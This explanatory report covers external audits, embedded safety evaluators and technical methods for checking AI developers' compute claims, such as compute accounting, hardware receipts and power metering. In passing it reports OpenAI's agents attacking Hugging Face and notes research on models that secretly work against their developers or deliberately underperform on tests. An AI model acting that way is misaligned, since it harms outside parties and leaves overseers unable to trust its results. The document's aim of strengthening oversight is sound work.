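Anthropic's current policy provides for two kinds of outside review. The first, a roughly annual third-party review, is closer to an audit in form because the reviewer compares the company's conduct with its promises. But Anthropic limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under the old policy, such a reviewer could have confirmed that staff carried out a preliminary assessment without recalculating K. The clause also doesn't require Anthropic to publish the findings.

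The second is the external review of Risk Reports. Reviewers receive a nearly unredacted report and have 30 days to comment publicly on its reasoning, its conclusions and the redactions in the public version. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The policy entitles them to the report and some answers to follow-up questions, but not to training logs, so the review is still expert comment on a document. Reviewers also may not disclose a model's architecture, cost or size, so one who found a mistake in a compute total couldn't publish the correct figure.

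Anthropic has to commission this external review only if the Trust asks for one or if a Risk Report meets two conditions. The report must cover a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and its redactions must be so significant that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call these conditions narrow and note that Anthropic still judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic has since stated in a securities filing that it has met the research threshold, so its next Risk Report may be the first to require an external review if the redactions are significant enough.

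Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires. METR published its first review of one of the company's risk reports in October 2025, before the policy required such reviews.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator could, in principle, do much of the worked audit without waiting for the company to prepare a file.

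On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work on these terms. Anthropic said that some information, such as details of its compute and training, was too commercially sensitive to publish, so it was giving evaluators deep access instead. That reasoning applies well to an audit of compute records, but the announcement doesn't say that anyone will carry one out.

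Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Without the architecture, they probably couldn't check a compute total by multiplying parameters by training tokens, so they would have to rely on the number of chips and the hours they ran.

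Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact what they publish, but the evaluators can challenge the redactions in public. METR is in the third tier, with employee-like access and similar publication rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

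OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can see some of what OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models. Apollo Research will look for models that might secretly work against their developers, Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will study alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. That run would matter a good deal in any calculation of K, but none of the four agreed to check compute records.

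In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He also reports that OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, so these figures could supply part of the performance form of K, but not the scaling curve.

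### The dispute over publication

On 13 October, two days before Anthropic announced METR's access, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* described a dispute over who would control the evaluators' reports. Two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. That was hard to reconcile with the companies' statements in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control" and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". One source said that Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have changed by 8 October.

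Both companies disputed the description. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it didn't seek approval over full reports and only redacted confidential information. Reuters also saw a contract of the kind labs already use, which can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

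One of the agency's sources said that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. In an audit of an interval, the overlap is almost complete, and a company could remove the entire finding by redacting one number. The contract should therefore state before the audit starts that the verdict, the name of the baseline and the assessment dates aren't confidential.

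### Cost, leaks, dependence and standards

An audit would cost little compared with the computing it checks. At $2 an hour, the 121 million chip-hours in the worked example would cost about $242 million, so a $1 million audit would add around 0.4%. The demand on senior engineers' time may be a greater burden than the fee, since they would have to explain old logs while trying to finish a new model. Auditing only the claims close to the limit would reduce this burden.

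Leaks are a more serious worry, because an auditor who has seen two companies' multipliers knows something valuable to either company. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict controls. According to Reuters, the labs discussed having employees watch evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The second idea would further limit the supply of qualified evaluators, which is already small. METR now has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if such a rule exists, it must apply to individual staff.

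Uncomfortable evidence suggests that auditors depend on the companies' goodwill. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that the three investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. Reuters reported that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions.

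Rules about money wouldn't remove that pressure, because it comes from the company's power to refuse the next visit. They are also hard to apply in such a small industry. Brundage and colleagues mention that other fields often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as too much to earn from one client, but an auditor with five equal clients would earn 20% from each. A legal duty to accept an audit, like the one that begins in Illinois in 2028, would protect an auditor's independence better, particularly if someone other than the company chose the auditor.

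Standards are only beginning to appear. One, AEF-1, covers evaluators' independence, access and freedom to publish. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to license and inspect auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. They concede that nobody has agreed how large a change in capability should make an old audit out of date. The 4x interval was meant to answer much the same question. Without a common standard, an auditor can still start by testing a figure against the developer's own written method.

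## Technical methods for verifying how much compute was used

An auditor who checks a compute figure against the developer's logs still has to trust that the logs are genuine. Researchers have proposed methods that would reduce that need, such as repeating some of the work on other machines or building tamper-resistant counters into the chips. Regulators don't yet use them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom rely on compute figures that developers report themselves and have no independent technical way to check them.

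### From treaties to a single company

Most of the proposals concern international agreements. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was complying with an AI agreement. They assume that a cheater would have a state's resources, but add that many of the methods could also support domestic regulation of companies.

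A company is easier to check than a state in some respects, because a government can order it to cooperate and the verifier doesn't need equipment that two rival states would both trust. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that within one country, cloud providers could act as trusted intermediaries and verify how their customers use the chips. Ansari rates cloud billing and usage records as ready for this purpose now. But each provider sees only its own machines, so these records don't cover chips that a developer owns.

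An effective-compute claim is harder to check than a fixed limit on training compute because it compares two models, perhaps trained a year apart on different chips. A treaty that banned training runs above a fixed total could set that total low enough to allow for measurement error. But a model reported at 3.5x its baseline is close enough to a 4x limit for a modest error to matter. The baseline model may also predate any new measuring equipment. If a developer installed tamper-resistant counters tomorrow, the counters would record the compute used to train its next model, but a verifier would still have to take the baseline's training compute from the developer's logs.

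### Compute accounting

In compute accounting, the verifier tries to explain everything a developer's chips did over some period, so that no room remains for a large undeclared training run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe the procedure in detail. It has three steps:

1. The developer declares every workload, including experiments and answering users as well as training, and keeps the code, data and results.
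2. The verifier reruns a random sample of the declared work and checks that the results match.
3. The verifier adds up the computation in the declared work and compares it with what the chips could have done.

Suppose the baseline took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer declares that its new model took 8.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.75 times as much, and used methods twice as efficient. K is then 1.75 × 2 = 3.5.

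The developer makes the second step possible by saving the model's parameters at regular points, which divides the training run into segments. The verifier loads one saved version, trains it on the declared data and checks that the result matches the next saved version. If 5% of the segments are false and a rerun always exposes a false one, a verifier who checks 60 randomly chosen segments has a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a run of 10,000 segments, those 60 are 0.6% of the training. Repeating them for the new model would cost about $730,000 at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and $2 per chip-hour.

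Even when a developer has been honest, rerunning its computation may not give exactly the same result. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer, and the order can vary between types of chip or even between runs on the same chip. Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind avoided this when it trained the first Gemini models by using computing infrastructure that behaved identically every time. Without such infrastructure, the verifier has to learn how much variation is normal. In some training experiments, the random variation was small compared with the signs of a false declaration, but those experiments don't establish that the same holds for the largest runs.

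The rerun must also take place on a secure cluster, so that the developer can be confident nobody will copy its model. The developer has to keep the inputs, too. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing users' questions would add only around 0.01% to the cost of answering them, so privacy is a bigger obstacle than expense.

For the third step, the simplest of their methods is to count the hours for which chips were active and work out how many of those hours the declared work needed:

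chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Suppose the developer's cluster has 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and was active for 100 days. That is 120 million chip-hours. The developer declares 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of work in total, including the new model's training. At 40% utilization, the declared work would take 104 million chip-hours. The other 16 million could have supplied another 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of undeclared work.

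A wholly secret model is unlikely to matter with a gap of that size, because a model trained from scratch on 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need methods nearly nine times as efficient as the baseline's to reach 4x. But the developer could also have used the missing hours to continue training the declared model. At a multiplier of 2, that model would pass 4x after another 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, little more than half of the gap. Accounting for 87% of the chips' time is therefore not enough to confirm that the model is below the limit.

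The result also depends heavily on utilization, which Baker and colleagues say can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. They recommend that the verifier assume a high figure, because a developer that ran its chips more efficiently than expected would have computation to spare. Assuming 50% utilization raises the unexplained computation in the example from 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An honest developer that achieved only 40% would then seem unable to account for nearly a third of its chip-hours.

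These methods cover only the chips the verifier knows about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a cluster, which would give the verifier raw evidence to compare with the declarations. It explicitly does not address undeclared chips elsewhere. Purchase records, cloud bills and employees are the most likely ways to find a company's undeclared chips.

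### Operations needed and operations performed

Even an honestly declared total may differ from the amount of computation the chips performed. During training, a chip produces many intermediate results that it will need again later. Developers often have the chips recompute these results because fetching them from memory can be slower.

Suppose a developer declares a training run at 10²⁵ FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they recomputed intermediate results. Both figures are correct. The declared figure counts each necessary operation once, as does the formula based on parameters and training tokens, while the higher figure includes the repeats. A verifier who compared the declaration with a hardware counter would find 50% more computation than declared and might wrongly suspect a hidden run.

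For an interval, the repeats cancel out if the developer counts them the same way for both models. If the true ratio is 3 and the chips performed 1.5 times the necessary operations for each model, counting the repeats only for the new model raises the ratio to 4.5, and counting them only for the baseline lowers it to 2. Someone could do this by accident if they took one figure from a research paper and the other from a cluster's logs.

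Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier who measures hardware operations could agree with the developer on a maximum ratio of operations performed to operations needed. A ratio of exactly 1 would leave nothing to dispute, but the developer would have to stop recomputing results, which would make training considerably less efficient.

### Hardware receipts

A more ambitious idea is for the chips to keep a record that the developer can't alter. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor that monitors it. Whenever the chip passed a result to another chip, the small processor would attach a signed "receipt" showing how much computation had gone into it. The next chip would add its own work to the receipt and pass it on. By the end of training, the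 receipts would trace the model's final weights (its learned parameters) back to their random starting values and show the total computation used.

The receipts must list each chip's contribution separately so that no operations are counted twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The correct total is 3,000, but if each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and record 5,000. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that chips already exchange during training.

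The hardware could sign a simpler statement, such as that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, so a developer wouldn't have to publish the list. In principle, the hardware could also certify that one model took less than twice the training compute of another without revealing either total, which would address much of the commercial argument for secrecy.

The resulting total wouldn't quite match the European Commission's. Petrie and Aarne say receipts might miss work that a chip never passes on, such as failed attempts at generating training examples, while the Commission tells developers to count discarded samples. If the outputs used to distil a small model came with their receipts, the total could also include the compute used to train the larger model, which the Commission leaves out. Data from outside the system would have no receipt, so an auditor would have to establish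 where it came from.

The technology is years from use. Petrie and colleagues call their descriptions "rough sketches" and aren't confident that every mechanism is practical. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimated that deployment would take two to four years if the equipment proved easy to add to existing chips. If manufacturers had to build it into new chips, Petrie and Aarne estimated that those chips would displace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after serious work began. A manufacturer that started in January 2027 would therefore reach that point between late 2030 and late 2034.

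A year after those estimates, Ansari still said on-chip compute metering needed research and development, and cited an assessment that no working prototypes existed. A weaker version could arrive sooner, since Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that track operations, although the company designed them for debugging rather than to resist tampering. Ansari considers adapted counters the cheapest option and suggests using them for domestic regulation where cloud providers cooperate. They would work better for a cloud provider confirming a customer's figure than for a developer reporting on chips it owns.

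### Power measurements

Every operation uses energy, so a verifier might work out how much computation took place by metering the power supply. A meter has the advantage of being separate from the chips and their software, and a data center operator could add one without replacing anything.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how much power readings would reveal if the operator were trying to deceive the verifier. They calculated an upper bound on the undeclared computation the operator could have run without it being detectable from the readings. They expressed this bound as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity, which is the most computation it could do in the same period using the number format the operator had declared.

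With only the power readings and a confirmed number format, the verifier couldn't rule out undeclared work of up to 1.16 times the machine's nominal capacity. This bound can exceed 1 because the same chips perform more operations per second in some number formats than in others. The bound is deliberately cautious, and the true figure may be lower, but an experiment showed that the true figure is at least 0.41.

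The next table applies the bounds to the cluster in the compute-accounting example, which could perform 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at peak speed. This is only an illustration, because the researchers measured one chip model, Nvidia's A100, and didn't calculate a bound for a whole data center.

| What the verifier can rely on | Bound on undeclared computation | In the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
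| Power readings and a confirmed number format | 1.16 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| The same, and rerunning the declared work | 0.34 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| The same, with every further restriction in the study | 0.059 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The bottom row sets a tight limit on secret training, leaving less than 6% of the machine's capacity unexplained. It is less useful for checking the interval, because the unexplained compute is still about twice the 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP that would take the declared model from 3.5x to 4x. It also depends on favourable assumptions, including that any undeclared work resembles the AI workloads the researchers measured. Both lower bounds require the verifier to know the chips' operating conditions, which no deployable method can yet establish from outside.

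Electrical measurements may be better at showing what kind of work a chip did than how much. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports detecting at least 99.9% of the time windows in which a chip was training a model when it should only have been running one, but the method doesn't count FLOP.

### What a FLOP total can't establish

Even if the technology worked perfectly and a verifier could confirm that the new model took exactly 1.75 times the baseline's training compute, K would still be unknown because it also depends on the multiplier. K is 3.5 with a multiplier of 2 and about 4.4 with a multiplier of 2.5, and the hardware record could be the same in both cases.

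Baker and colleagues explain that compute is easier to account for than the other resources that go into AI because it requires large numbers of specialized chips, which occupy buildings and consume a great deal of power. Algorithms have almost no physical footprint. A change to a training recipe might be a few lines of code, which nobody could detect by counting chips or measuring power use.

The performance form of effective compute leaves out the new model's training compute altogether, so a FLOP total is even less useful for checking it. Receipts could confirm the compute behind each of the smaller runs used to fit the baseline's scaling curve. Compute accounting might help more, though its designers didn't have this use in mind. It requires the developer to declare every workload, so the verifier would see any training runs the developer had left out of the fit.

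Receipts also can't show that the developer chose the right baseline, because they would establish how much compute went into a particular set of weights but not whether that model ever had a comprehensive assessment. Petrie and colleagues describe how the same hardware could prove that a particular model got a certain score on a particular test, without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. They report that others have already built a prototype on existing chips. Such a proof would link test results to the baseline's weights, but someone would still have to judge whether the tests amounted to a comprehensive assessment. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that detecting a model trained to underperform on tests is an unsolved problem.

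How much weight coding or science should have in the overall score is a decision about which abilities matter, so it can't be settled by measurement. A technical method could at most prove that the developer hadn't changed the tests or weightings since before training. The developer could publish a digital fingerprint of them before training began and reveal the originals to the verifier afterwards. If the originals matched the fingerprint, the developer couldn't have picked the weightings to suit the result.

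### Repeating small experiments under supervision

The rerunning step in compute accounting suggests a way to check the algorithmic multiplier, though this is an inference and Baker and colleagues don't propose it.

The developer would give the verifier the complete training recipes for the baseline and the new model on a secure cluster. The verifier would first rerun a few segments of each model's training with its recipe. If the results matched the original training, these would be the recipes the developer had really used, not versions prepared for the inspection. The verifier would then train small models of several sizes of its choosing with both recipes, and measure how much more compute the baseline recipe needed to reach the same scores. The developer wouldn't know the sizes in advance, so it couldn't select the ones that gave the most favorable result.

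The cost would be manageable. Five runs of the new recipe, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOP, and five of the old recipe at about twice the compute, would use around 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP in total. A thousand chips could finish them in under two weeks for about $600,000. The developer might object less to the price than to handing over the two recipes, which are among its most valuable secrets.

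Supervised experiments would be good evidence that the developer had reported its small-scale results honestly. Outsiders would still need to extrapolate from those results, because the largest of these runs would use less than a four-hundredth of the new model's training compute and, as Gundlach and colleagues found, some improvements help more at larger scales. Some methods may not work at all in small models. For example, a small model might never solve the hard problems from which a large one learns by trial and error, so an experiment at 10²³ FLOP could miss that gain completely.

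Suppose the multiplier were 1.8 at 10²¹ FLOP and 2.0 at 10²³. If it stopped rising there, K for the new model would be 3.5, as the developer claimed. If it kept rising at the same rate up to the new model's 8.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would reach about 2.34, and K would be 4.1. The verifier could justify only a range of 3.5x to 4.1x. Whether an assessment was due would depend on whether the developer's framework applied the 4x limit to the top of the range or to the developer's best guess.
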